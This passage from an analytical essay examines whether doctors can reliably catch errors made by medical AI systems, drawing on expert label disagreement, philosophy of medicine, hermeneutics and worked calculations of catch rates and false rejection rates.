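Official definitions can also lag behind doctors' use of a word. Until 2024, the standard definition of sepsis in children dated from 2005 and required only an infection and signs of inflammation, according to CIDRAP's *New pediatric sepsis criteria shift focus to organ dysfunction*. Yet most children's doctors who answered a survey already used the word for life-threatening infections, as SCCM's *Sepsis Definitions* reports. A model trained on the official definition in those years would have learned to flag many children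 whose own doctors would not have called them septic. Codes in medical records can lag too. In February 2026, SNOMED International asked for comments in *Revision of Sepsis Modelling and Descriptions* on a plan to align its sepsis codes with Sepsis-3, a definition published ten years earlier.

### How a three-to-two vote becomes a certain output

Suppose five radiologists look at a chest X-ray. Three say the heart is enlarged and two say it is not. The developers take a majority vote and store the label "enlarged". As Lionetti and colleagues point out, majority voting treats a finding that six of ten experts support the same as one that all ten support.

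The model then estimates a probability $p$ that the heart is enlarged, and training penalises it for differing from the label. With the usual penalty and the label "enlarged", the cost is

$$-\log p$$

which is lowest when $p = 1$. Training therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty, exactly as it would if the vote had been five to nothing. When the model is in use, the system usually turns the probability into a yes or no. Gitau gives the example of a cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else. The doctor sees only "plasma cell".

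Testing does not reveal the problem, because the test labels also come from majority votes. If 60% of all radiologists would call the heart enlarged, a new panel of five would vote that it is not enlarged about 32% of the time. The model's answer of "enlarged" would then be marked incorrect instead of correct, although neither the patient nor the model had changed.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, measured the effect on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists who read the same X-rays matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, but only 63% of the time when they had split three to two. These rates are close to the predictions of a simple model in which each new expert agrees with the majority as often as the first five did, which is 60% of the time for a three-to-two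 split. On 100 images with such splits, that expert would have only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching 80 or more of the majority labels.

Bad models are also hard to recognise on images that radiologists disagree about. When the five radiologists were unanimous about whether an X-ray showed a tube, pacemaker or other device, the other radiologists were right 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 72%. When the five split three to two, the figures were 67% and 60%. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports a similar pattern for skin disease. In one set of cases, dermatologists were right 92% of the time when a panel of three agreed, but 62% when all three disagreed. The AI's accuracy fell less, from 82% to 63%, so the doctors' advantage disappeared.

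### Ways to keep the disagreement

Developers can train on the spread of opinions instead of the majority verdict. The label for the X-ray is then 0.6, which researchers call a soft label, and the penalty becomes

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = 0.6$. A model trained this way can report that experts would probably be divided. Gitau also suggests letting a model decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to an expert.

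Testers can also keep the experts' disagreement in the test. Lionetti and colleagues count an image that six of ten experts call positive as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. On several medical imaging tasks, this changed which model ranked first and made the rankings more stable. Tichý and colleagues set aside any patch of decay that only one expert had marked, so marking it neither raised nor lowered the detector's score. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes STAPLE, a method that estimates how reliable each expert is and weights their outlines of a lesion accordingly. This makes sense if there is one true outline that some experts see better than others, but less sense if the edge itself is vague.

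The case for soft labels is stronger in testing than in training. Lionetti and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that training on uncertainty gives better results, even by their own measures. An early experiment with non-experts, *Crowd disagreement about medical images is informative* (2018), found that the amount of disagreement about a skin lesion helped predict the diagnosis, but that predictions were best when the researchers removed the disagreement from the data.

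A soft label also leaves out why the experts disagreed. A label of 0.6 is the same whether the image was blurred, the experts used different cut-offs, or they had different views about what is worth treating. A doctor would get a better scan in the first case, ask about definitions in the second, and talk with the patient in the third.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two readers who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that two radiologists read 100 images, each calls 30 of them positive, and they agree on 80. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "positive" on 30% × 30% = 9% of images and both say "negative" on 70% × 70% = 49%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

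$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The Spanish melanoma study found a kappa of about 0.5, so the example is realistic.

The two radiologists agree on 80 of 100 images, but most of that agreement is on negatives. They both call 60 images negative and 20 positive, and each calls 10 positive that the other calls negative. Of the 40 images that at least one of them calls positive, they agree on only half.

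Suppose a third radiologist, just as good, agrees with each of the others on 80 images. If a tester uses the first radiologist's answers as the reference standard, the third will seem to make 20 mistakes and miss a third of the positive cases. She can't avoid this by being more careful, because on the 20 images where the first two disagree, any answer she gives will contradict one of them. An AI system in her place would get the same score, and so would a doctor checking the AI.

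High agreement among readers does not show that they are right. *In Vivo Comparison of Laser Fluorescence, Near-Infrared Transillumination, and Conventional Methods* found that examiners who looked for decay between teeth by eye agreed well with one another, but their findings differed significantly from the reference standard.

### Theories of health in the design of a model

Developers who want a model to detect disease have to decide what disease is, even if they never discuss it. The philosopher Christopher Boorse holds that biology and statistics determine what counts as a disease. On his account, a part of the body functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction at least about as well as it typically does in people of the same age and sex. A disease is an internal state that reduces a function below that level. Capability accounts, which draw on the work of Martha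 Nussbaum, define health as a person's real ability to do the basic things that a decent human life requires.

In an invented example, two developers label the same hearing tests, each to train a model. The first follows Boorse, compares each person's results with those of others of the same age and sex, and labels the lowest results as disease. The second follows the capability account and also asks whether people can follow a conversation, work and see friends. A woman of 85 who hears as well as most women her age but can no longer follow a conversation is healthy according to the first developer and unhealthy according to the second. A man born deaf, who signs fluently and lives and works among other signers, has a disease on Boorse's account but may be in good health on the capability account. The two models could therefore give these people opposite results, even if neither developer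 made a technical mistake.

Casacuberta and colleagues apply the same choice to the design of an imagined app that monitors snoring. A team that thinks like Boorse would collect biological data such as weight, age and pauses in breathing. A team that thinks in terms of capabilities would also collect data on housing, food and work, so it would need more sensitive information and rely on more proxy labels. Casacuberta and colleagues expect the first app to be simpler and more accurate and the second to be less prone to bias, but they do not compare real apps. "Accurate" here means agreement with labels already supplied by Boorse's theory.

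Neither theory gives developers everything they need. Casacuberta and colleagues object that Boorse's comparison groups depend on values. He compares people of the same age, but nobody would compare smokers only with other smokers and call their lungs normal. The problem with capability accounts is that items on Nussbaum's list, such as being able to play, are hard to turn into data. The paper proposes that developers publish a short statement of what they mean by their main terms and how those meanings affected their decisions. A doctor who had such a statement for the hearing model would at least know why it had passed the 85-year-old woman.

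Contino (2023), in *Reconciling art and science in the era of personalised medicine*, explains the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem's view that health is a person's ability to adapt to a changing environment, so each patient should be judged by their own standard. If Canguilhem was right, no label based on a population can fully settle whether a particular person is ill.

### When "catching an error" has no fixed meaning

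Premises 3 and 4 of the safeguard argument assume that an output is either right or wrong and that a good doctor can tell which. Suppose the sepsis model gives a man a high score. His doctor takes cultures and starts antibiotics, and the man's kidneys get worse. Two days later the doctor finds another explanation for his illness and stops the antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3 the man had sepsis, so the alert was correct. Under the surveillance definition he did not have sepsis and the alert was false, partly because the doctor stopped the antibiotics before he had been treated for long enough to meet that definition.

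Whether this doctor caught an error depends on which definition is used. The doctor has to decide which sense of the term matters for this patient and this decision. For the man with failing kidneys, the doctor needs to know whether an infection is damaging his organs and whether antibiotics would help. A dentist may agree that a mark on an X-ray shows early decay but decide against a filling, because early decay can stop or heal. To judge whether a treatment is "futile", the doctor also has to find out what the patient values.

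This gives premise 2 some support, since the doctor may have information about the answer's purpose that the model lacks. But it weakens the safeguard argument, because a doctor can explain away almost any disagreement with a model by claiming to have used a term in a different sense. A hospital could guard against this by asking doctors to write down which sense they are using, and what would prove them wrong, before they know the patient's outcome.

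### The reply that most questions are clear

A supporter of the safeguard argument can reply that most clinical questions are not like this. A vague boundary still leaves many clear cases on both sides. Failing to mention a drug allergy is an error on any definition, and Lionetti and colleagues say experts usually agree on broken bones. Developers can also choose targets with stable definitions. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* contrasts sepsis with death in hospital, which studies typically define in the same way. Training can also reduce disagreement. *Accuracy in diagnosing caries in young permanent molars using interproximal radiographic imaging* cites studies in which dental examiners reached kappas from about 0.6 to above 0.9, and stresses the value of practising together first.

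The reply is right about many cases but less convincing for patients who may be ill. The data from Elangovan and colleagues make it possible to count how the five radiologists voted on the X-rays that the majority called positive.

| Finding | Positive by majority | Five to nothing | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 6 | 73 | 72 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 264 | 142 | 67 | 55 |
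| Tube, pacemaker or other device | 261 | 158 | 74 | 29 |

The radiologists unanimously agreed on whether the heart was enlarged in 162 of the 500 X-rays, and in 156 of those they said it was not. When a majority saw an enlarged heart, the vote was three to two almost half the time. They agreed much more about devices and cloudy areas, so the reply has to be judged separately for each finding. These X-rays come from a test set, and those from a hospital's ordinary mix of patients may be easier or harder to interpret.

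Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases on which experts agree and cases on which they disagree. In a test of doctors as a safeguard, this would separate plain mistakes that doctors missed from reasonable differences of opinion. A doctor who accepts a wrong output on an X-ray that the experts all read the same way has very probably missed an error, but if the experts were split three to two, two of the five would have accepted that output as well.

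## What it means for a doctor to interpret an output

A doctor who knows how a model learned and what its labels meant still has to work out what an output means for a particular patient. People who rely on doctors to make medical AI safe call this interpretation, usually without explaining what it involves. Philosophers of medicine have studied it since the 1980s under the name hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Their work mostly concerns premise 2 of the safeguard argument, that the doctor has information or understanding that the system lacks.

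### From reading texts to understanding patients

Hermeneutics started as a set of methods for reading difficult texts, such as scripture and law. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer turned it into a general theory of understanding in *Truth and Method* (1960). He argued that people always bring expectations to what they are trying to understand. Someone who opens a letter guesses from the first line what it is about, then corrects that guess when a later sentence doesn't fit. Gadamer called such guesses fore-understanding, or prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made before all the evidence is in. *Intentional presence and the accompaniment of dying patients* explains that he thought it neither possible nor desirable to understand something without them.

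Gadamer used the word "horizon" for everything a person can see from where she stands, given her upbringing, training and language. In a good conversation, each person comes to see part of what the other sees. This is usually called a "fusion of horizons" in English, although *Interpretation and the art of care* points out that the German literally means a melting. For example, deciding whether to operate on a patient's back takes both the patient's knowledge of what the pain stops him from doing and the surgeon's knowledge of how often an operation relieves such pain.

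Drew Leder (1990), in *Clinical interpretation*, applied hermeneutics to the clinic by comparing the doctor to a critic reading a novel or a judge applying a law. The doctor reads four "texts". The experiential text is the illness as the patient lives it. The narrative text takes shape when the doctor takes the patient's history. The physical text is the body as the doctor examines it, and the instrumental text is what diagnostic technology produces, such as X-rays, blood counts and heart tracings. The doctor looks for a reading that makes sense of all four. If the blood count is normal but the patient looks grey and can't stand, the doctor has misread something or needs another test.

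Interpretation starts before the doctor has a symptom to work with. Wardrope and Reuber (2022), in *The hermeneutics of symptoms*, describe a patient who reports a "nagging discomfort", which the clinician turns into "chest pain". That wording is already one interpretation of the experience among several, and often the only one that reaches the record.

Fredrik Svenaeus (2000), in *Hermeneutics of clinical practice*, rejected the comparison between interpreting a patient and reading a text. He examined three proposals for what a "text" could be in medicine, found none satisfactory, and concluded that clinical interpretation is a dialogue of the kind Gadamer described. The doctor and patient are unequal, and they meet for the sake of the patient's health, a purpose that readers of novels don't have. Because the two are talking, the patient can correct a doctor who misunderstands, which isn't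 possible when reading a text.

In Leder's scheme, an AI output is another instrumental text, but unlike the others, it is a reading of other texts. A sepsis score is derived from laboratory values, vital signs and nurses' entries, whereas an X-ray comes from the patient's body. A doctor who is worried by a high lactate result and then sees a high score may feel that a second source has confirmed the worry, even though the same lactate result helped to produce the score. The system also has only the parts of the experiential and narrative texts that somebody has entered.

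*Hermeneutics in science and medicine* (1990), a reply to Leder's essay, argued that he had understated his case and that the science behind medicine is interpretation too. *Is medicine hermeneutics all the way down?* treats relativism, the idea that every reading is as good as any other, as only a possible consequence of this view. If relativism did follow, there would be no wrong outputs for doctors to catch. But a doctor can accept that all diagnosis involves interpretation and still think that some interpretations are wrong, because a patient whose tumour is overlooked gets worse.

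### Prejudgement and bias

Kudina and de Boer use Gadamer to question the way most people talk about bias in medical AI. Their argument has four premises.

1. Doctors cannot diagnose without prejudgements, which direct their attention and suggest the first hypotheses.
2. Nobody can become fully aware of their own prejudgements or get rid of them all.
3. AI systems carry biases from their designers and data, and these also direct the doctor's attention, so machine bias joins human bias in every diagnosis.
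4. To demand an AI system free of all bias is therefore to ask for something that no person or machine can achieve.

Kudina and de Boer conclude that doctors should treat the system as an "equally biased dialogical partner" instead of hoping for a purely objective answer.

A test result has no definite meaning without some prior judgement of how likely the patient is to have the disease. Suppose that a test detects 90% of people with a disease and gives a false alarm in 10% of those without it. If a doctor initially puts a patient's chance of having the disease at 2%, a positive result raises it to about 16%. If she initially puts it at 30%, the same result raises it to about 79%.

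Prejudgements can also make doctors miss things. Kudina and de Boer describe an experiment in which Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for small lumps in lung scans, without telling them that one scan contained a picture of a gorilla. Most of the radiologists (83%) did not notice it, although eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Presumably the expectation that helped them find lumps also made them less likely to notice anything else.

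Doctors tend to look at a skin blemish itself, but Philipp Tschandl and colleagues found that an AI system for skin lesions also used the skin around it. That skin often shows long-term sun damage, a sign of a precancerous growth called actinic keratosis. When the researchers taught medical students to look there too, the students correctly identified 47.3% of these growths, up from 32.5%. In South Korea, teams of at least five senior and junior doctors compared an AI system's suggested treatments with their own proposals. Displaying the system on a large screen made it easier for the juniors to disagree with their seniors. Kudina and de Boer present these meetings as a model, but give no figures on whether they led to better decisions.

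The argument is weak because it uses "bias" in two senses. In the first premise it means a starting expectation that evidence can correct, while in complaints about unfair algorithms it means a systematic error that affects some patients. People cannot do without starting expectations, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to tolerate a particular systematic error. The maker of the care programme algorithm could not have removed all bias from it, but a better label removed most of the racial gap.

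Gadamer's account itself suggests asking, as a stricter test, whether the encounter gives the doctor a chance to correct the prejudgement. The care programme algorithm fails this test, because nothing a sick patient told her doctor could have revealed that equally sick patients had higher scores. Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, observes that people can allow for a known bias when they interpret data, but not for an undetected one. The system therefore needs to be audited for bias before doctors enter into dialogue with it.

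Even an accurate prejudgement can harm a group. For example, LLMs reasonably suggested a different disease in young women with headaches than in young men, but wrongly treated it as less urgent. A doctor therefore has to ask both whether an expectation is true of most such patients and how acting on it would affect the patient.

Kudina and de Boer warn that AI systems present patients as data and can push the patient's own story into the background, which leaves a conversation between doctor and machine. Patients then have to speak up about whatever the data leave out, and those who share no language with the doctor or are too ill to talk would lose most. If these groups are also poorly represented in the training data, the safeguard will be weakest for the patients who need it most.

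### Knowledge that resists being put into words

Karches (2025), in *Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine*, makes the stronger claim that AI can help doctors but faces inherent limits in taking a medical history, examining a patient, reasoning towards a diagnosis and agreeing on a treatment. Predictions that AI will replace doctors assume that people can state all knowledge in propositions (sentences that are true or false) without losing anything. According to Karches, human understanding also depends on judgements inherited from a history, on conversations that can call a person's own prejudices into question, and on having a body, all of which AI lacks. If Karches is right, premise 2 will hold for every future system.

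The point about propositions fits older medical software better than current models. In early expert systems, programmers wrote out rules such as "if the patient has these three signs, consider this disease". An LLM contains billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can translate them into a list of sentences. Its skill resembles the know-how of an experienced doctor who recognises a sick child at a glance and can't fully say how. Karches can still object that LLMs learned mainly from text, in which people record only part of what they know. That gives us reason to expect gaps, but it doesn't show that no system could fill them.

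The claim about dialogue has also become harder to defend. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 on AMIE, an LLM system that took histories by text chat from actors playing patients in 159 cases. Specialists rated it above 20 primary care doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, and its diagnoses were more accurate. The comparison favoured the machine, since doctors rarely consult by typing to strangers, and actors have rehearsed their answers. But the system asked questions, and the answers affected its diagnoses. Karches could reply that Gadamer meant more than this by dialogue, because a conversation can change a person's outlook but usually doesn't change a model's stored numbers. That may be correct as philosophy, but for the patient's safety it matters more whether the questions lead to the right diagnosis.

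Karches's best point is that a doctor can examine the patient's body directly. A doctor can press on an abdomen and feel the muscles tighten, or notice that a patient holds her breath when she turns over. An LLM gets such findings only if a person or a sensor supplies them. But once the doctor types "rigid abdomen", the model can use the finding too. This suggests that the doctor's advantage is mainly being there to observe. Cameras and microphones may reduce this advantage, and a hurried doctor who skips the examination doesn't have it.

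Doctors attach importance to things they find hard to put into words. *Discovering clinical phronesis* (Boudreau, Wykretowicz and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 11 doctors whose colleagues admired their clinical work. "Phronesis" is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation requires. Gut feelings and close attention to the patient were among the main themes. The interviews are good evidence of how respected doctors describe their work, but the researchers did not check how often the gut feelings were right, and doctors may remember the times they were right better than the times they were wrong.

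*Artificial Intelligence and Understanding in Medicine* (2026) distinguishes disease (what is wrong with the body), illness (what the patient experiences) and sickness (the social role of being unwell). AI may make diagnoses of disease more certain while obscuring the values involved in illness. On this account, doctors may contribute less to reading a scan than to deciding what to do with the result.

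### Interpreting an output that gives no reasons

Another objection applies even if doctors have a great deal of knowledge that machines lack. If a system shows only a score, there seems to be nothing to interpret, and the doctor can only accept or reject it. When a colleague suggests a diagnosis, however, the doctor can ask why, and the answer may expose a mistake.

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies keep their methods secret, users lack the training to understand them, and some models are too complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure would remove the first and training would remove the second, but the third would remain even for a doctor with a computer science degree and full access to the model.

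Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist who diagnoses one skin disease while an algorithm diagnoses another with about the same confidence. They ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether the superior would be right to be annoyed because the algorithm had given a clear answer. One philosophical theory of disagreement says that she should lose confidence when an equally competent judge disagrees, while another allows her to stand by her own view. Comparing the two confidence figures doesn't help much, because algorithms are often overconfident and people do not use numbers for confidence in the same way.

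Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argues that such cases threaten the doctor's epistemic authority, which gives patients good reason to accept her word on medical questions. This authority depends partly on her ability to explain her reasons when a patient asks. If she adopts an output she cannot explain, her training no longer helps her defend it, and she has no more authority on that question than anyone else who can read the output.

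Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments and judgements that can't be fully explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Their own judgements are often opaque to others. London therefore wanted evidence of an AI system's accuracy more than explanations of its outputs. Funer replies that a patient can at least question a doctor, and that many medical decisions are also about values, which evidence of accuracy can't settle.

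The point about values is convincing, but the contrast between doctors who give reasons and machines that don't is less clear than it was in 2022. The reasons doctors give may not be what led to their decisions, and the radiologists who missed the gorilla could not have explained why. LLMs give reasons whenever someone asks, but these may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

For a doctor who wants to catch errors, it may matter less than it seems whether an LLM's stated reason describes how it reached its answer, because the reason can also be a claim about the patient. Suppose an LLM rates a blood clot as unlikely and gives as its reason that the patient's leg is not swollen. The doctor may never find out whether this influenced the answer, but she can look at the leg. Experiments are needed to establish how much explanations help in practice, and *The Ethics and Epistemology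 of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites research suggesting that explanations can also create a false sense of justification.

Doctors can also interpret results that come without reasons, such as a laboratory result of high potassium. A doctor knows that red blood cells release potassium if they burst in the sample tube, so she repeats the test when the result doesn't fit the patient. This depends on knowing what the instrument responds to and how it goes wrong. Comparable knowledge about an AI system would cover the question it answers, the label it was trained to predict, the patients it was trained on and the inputs it uses. The comparison has limits, because laboratories have had decades to learn how potassium tests fail, while many failures of AI systems are still unknown.

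Funer concludes that accuracy is enough for some decisions, but that the need for insight grows with the consequences and the values at stake. A doctor might reasonably rely on an opaque but well-tested system to decide which of two scans to read first, but she should want much more insight before an output influences whether to end life support.

### When to overrule a system that is more accurate on average

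Pozzi and colleagues find three answers in the literature to what a doctor should do when she and the system disagree. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch hold that, considering only the evidence, she should defer to a system that outperforms her, although they worry that this would harm patient-centred medicine. Many laws and guidelines stress her power to overrule the system but don't explain when she should use it. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose asking another doctor for an opinion whenever the first doctor and the system disagree.

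Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the system is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor in 80. They share the cases that both get right, so the difference of ten must come from the cases in which they disagree. The system must therefore be right in ten more of those cases than the doctor, however much their errors overlap. The table shows two possibilities.

| Out of 100 cases | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
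|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the system right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |

A doctor who always insisted on her own view would be right in 8 of 26 disagreements in the first column and 2 of 14 in the second. To overrule the system, she needs a reason to think that this disagreement is different from the usual ones. Being confident isn't enough, because she was probably confident in many of the disagreements where she was wrong.

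The best reason for a doctor to overrule a system is relevant information that the system did not have. The same information can justify overruling one system but not another. Suppose she learns something that she does not usually learn in such cases, and that is three times as likely if her answer is right as if the system's is. In the first column, the odds in the system's favour fall from 18:8 to 18:24, so she is more likely to be right. In the second column, they fall from 12:2 to 12:6, so the system is still twice as likely to be right.

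She may also have reason to think that the 90% figure does not apply, for example because it comes from another hospital or from patients much older than this one. This kind of reason requires knowledge of the system more than of the patient. It is also easy to abuse, because every patient differs from the training patients in some way, so the difference has to be one that could plausibly affect the answer.

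A doctor can also accept that an output is probably right and still not act on it. If $m$ is the harm of leaving the disease untreated and $h$ is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it, treatment makes sense when the probability of disease is above

$$\frac{h}{h+m}$$

When a missed case is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 5%. If the system reports "no disease" and she thinks this is 90% likely to be correct, she should still treat, because the patient has a 10% chance of having the disease. She can do so while accepting that the output is probably correct.

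Pozzi and colleagues work through a case of this type. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is afraid of bleeding. The doctor can accept that the scan shows a clot and still disagree with the recommendation. She has talked to the patient, and she may weigh the risk of bleeding differently from the system. Blood thinners could cause bleeding, while monitoring leaves the clot untreated, and clinical guidelines do not settle which option is better.

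The paper suggests that the doctor might use the disagreement to reconsider and choose a shorter course of blood thinners. That could be sensible, but a compromise between two treatments is not necessarily safer than either, since a short course might cause a bleed and still fail to prevent another clot. The doctor would need evidence for the shorter course, as she would for the other two options.

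Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and that the second doctor may propose yet another treatment. A hospital that asks for one only after a disagreement also misses the errors on which doctor and system agree, which the paper calls "false confirmation". About 3% of the agreements are wrong in the first column of the table and about 9% in the second, where reviewing only disagreements would miss 8 of the system's 10 errors.

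Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single procedure will suit every disagreement. This seems right, but the doctor still has to work out what kind of disagreement she has.

### An invented case, step by step

A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department, and the nurse writes "chest pain since yesterday evening". Her heart tracing is normal, and so is her first blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The hospital's AI system uses these results, her age and sex, and the hours since the pain began. It puts her risk at 0.4%. The hospital lets doctors send patients home if the risk is below 1%.

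1. **What was the model asked?** According to its manual, it estimates the chance of a heart attack within 30 days. The score therefore has nothing to do with other dangerous causes of chest pain, such as a torn aorta or a clot in the lung, and the doctor has to consider those separately. This step uses knowledge about the system, but no information about the patient that the system lacked.

2. **What did its label mean?** The developers counted a heart attack only if the same group of hospitals recorded one. Patients who had one and went elsewhere counted as healthy, so the score is probably a little too low for everybody. That is no special reason to doubt it for this woman. Again, the doctor has used no new information about her.

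3. **Is this patient like the training patients?** The training data included thousands of women of about her age. Nearly all the patients had their first blood test more than three hours after the pain began, and according to the record so did she. The doctor has used only what the system also had, and so far the score looks reliable.

4. **What does the patient's story add?** The doctor asks her to describe the pain from the beginning. Yesterday evening she had a burning feeling after dinner, which she has had for years, and it was gone by bedtime. This morning, as she carried her shopping upstairs, a heavy feeling started in her chest. That was 40 minutes before the blood test. She had told the nurse that "it" had been bothering her since yesterday, and the nurse recorded two experiences as one symptom. **The system lacked this information.** It matters because troponin can take hours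 to rise, so a normal result after 40 minutes says little.

5. **What now follows?** The doctor has not shown that the woman is having a heart attack, only that the score depended on a wrong entry. She corrects the time and the system now gives a risk of 6%. She wants to repeat the blood test and the heart tracing over the next few hours. The woman would rather go home, because her husband has dementia and is alone. They agree that she will stay if a neighbour can sit with him. **This step also uses information that the system lacked**, about her life and what she is willing to accept.

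If the second blood test is normal too and no other cause turns up, the woman goes home and the first score will have pointed to the right answer. The doctor was still justified in not relying on it, given what she knew at the time. A doctor who never trusts low scores would also have kept the woman in hospital, but without interpreting anything, and he would have kept hundreds of other patients who had no reason to stay.

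The doctor had an advantage because she asked one open question and had a few minutes to listen to the answer. If she had only compared the score with the nurse's note, she would have found no disagreement, because the score was based on the note.

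## How to measure whether a doctor catches errors

The doctor who questioned the chest-pain score was justified, but that was only one case. A hospital that relies on her as a safeguard needs to know how often she notices a wrong output and how often she overrules a correct one. Studies of medical AI usually report doctors' average accuracy with and without the system, and neither rate can be calculated from those averages.

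Suppose a system gives a yes-or-no answer for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. One doctor accepts every answer. Another rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 60 of the 900 right ones. Both end up right about 900 patients, even though the first doctor catches none of the system's errors and the second catches 60 while adding 60 of her own.

Better accuracy with an AI system than without it is weak evidence that doctors catch the system's errors. If doctors alone are right 80% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time, doctors who copy its every answer will gain ten percentage points without catching a single error.

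The catch rate and the false rejection rate measure separately what the average combines. The second doctor has a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of about 7%, while both rates are zero for the first doctor. Many researchers describe the same behaviour in terms of reliance on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure this reliance, calls accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance".

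### When overruling does more good than harm

If a question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output makes the decision right, and rejecting a right output makes it wrong. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

$$\text{final error} = e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

where $e$ is the system's error rate, $d$ the catch rate and $f$ the false rejection rate. The first term counts the wrong outputs that get past the doctor, and the second counts the right outputs that she spoils.

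If the system errs in 10% of cases, and the doctor catches 60% of those errors but wrongly rejects 3% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 4% + 2.7% = 6.7%, a third lower than the system's own. If the doctor wrongly rejects 8% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 4% + 7.2% = 11.2%, and patients would do better with the system alone, even though the doctor still catches 60% of its errors.

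She improves on the system only if

$$f < \frac{e\,d}{1-e}$$

The table shows this limit for a doctor who catches 60% of errors.

| System's error rate | The doctor helps only if her false rejection rate is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

At an error rate of 2%, the system gives wrong outputs for 20 of 1,000 patients. The doctor catches 12 of these errors, but wrongly rejecting 12 of the 980 correct outputs would cancel the benefit. A better model makes fewer errors for her to catch, so even if her skill stays the same, fewer mistaken rejections are enough to cancel it.

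The formula requires the reference standard to be correct, which is doubtful where experts disagree. It also requires a question with only two possible answers. If a doctor is choosing from a long list of diagnoses, she may reject a wrong one and choose another wrong one, so $d$ should include only the errors that she corrects.

The table also keeps the catch rate fixed while the error rate falls, which is probably too optimistic. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a doctor who meets an error once a month may check less carefully than one who meets several a day. An experiment in which half the outputs are wrong may therefore overstate the catch rate in a hospital where 2% are wrong.

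### When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the system misses 20 of them and raises a false alarm for 80 healthy people. The two doctors in the next table each catch 60 of these 100 errors. The false rejection rate is 3% for the first doctor and 8% for the second.

| | Missed diseases | False alarms | All errors |
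|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Doctor who readily dismisses alarms | 31 | 36 | 67 |
| Doctor who looks hard for missed disease | 10 | 102 | 112 |

The first doctor removes 56 false alarms, but she finds only 4 of the 20 patients the system missed and dismisses 15 correct alarms. The second finds 12 of the missed patients and dismisses only 2 correct alarms, but she also suspects disease in 70 healthy people whom the system had cleared.

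Judged by total errors, the first doctor improves on the system and the second makes it worse. But the first doctor helps only if a missed disease is less than 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second helps if it is more than 2.2 times as bad. Most people would say that missing a cancer that is curable if found early is far more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. A study of doctors as a safeguard should therefore report four rates: how often they catch the system's missed diseases, how often they catch its false alarms, how often they wrongly reject its correct positive results, and how often they wrongly reject its correct negative results.

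### Agreeing with a wrong output without deferring to it

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in enough detail to work out all of these quantities except the split by type of error. The model, PulmoFoundation, reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with the model's prediction and once without. The two readings were four weeks apart, and half the pathologists had the model's help first. They had to distinguish tumours that started in the lung from those that had spread there, benign from malignant tissue during surgery, and one common type of lung cancer from another. For some tumours, they also had to identify the organ the cancer came from.

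With the model, the pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight improved. The model alone was right 97.7% of the time. The table sorts the 5,264 pairs of readings by who was right.

| Pathologist without AI | Model | Readings | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 797 | 473 | 324 |
| Right | Wrong | 34 | 22 | 12 |
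| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 | 82 |

The model was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of them, a catch rate of 22%. The model was right in 5,144 readings, and the pathologists were wrong in 344 of those, a false rejection rate of 6.7%. The formula gives a final error rate of 8.3%, which is what the trial found. With so few catches, the pathologists would have needed a false rejection rate below about 0.5% to make fewer errors than the model.

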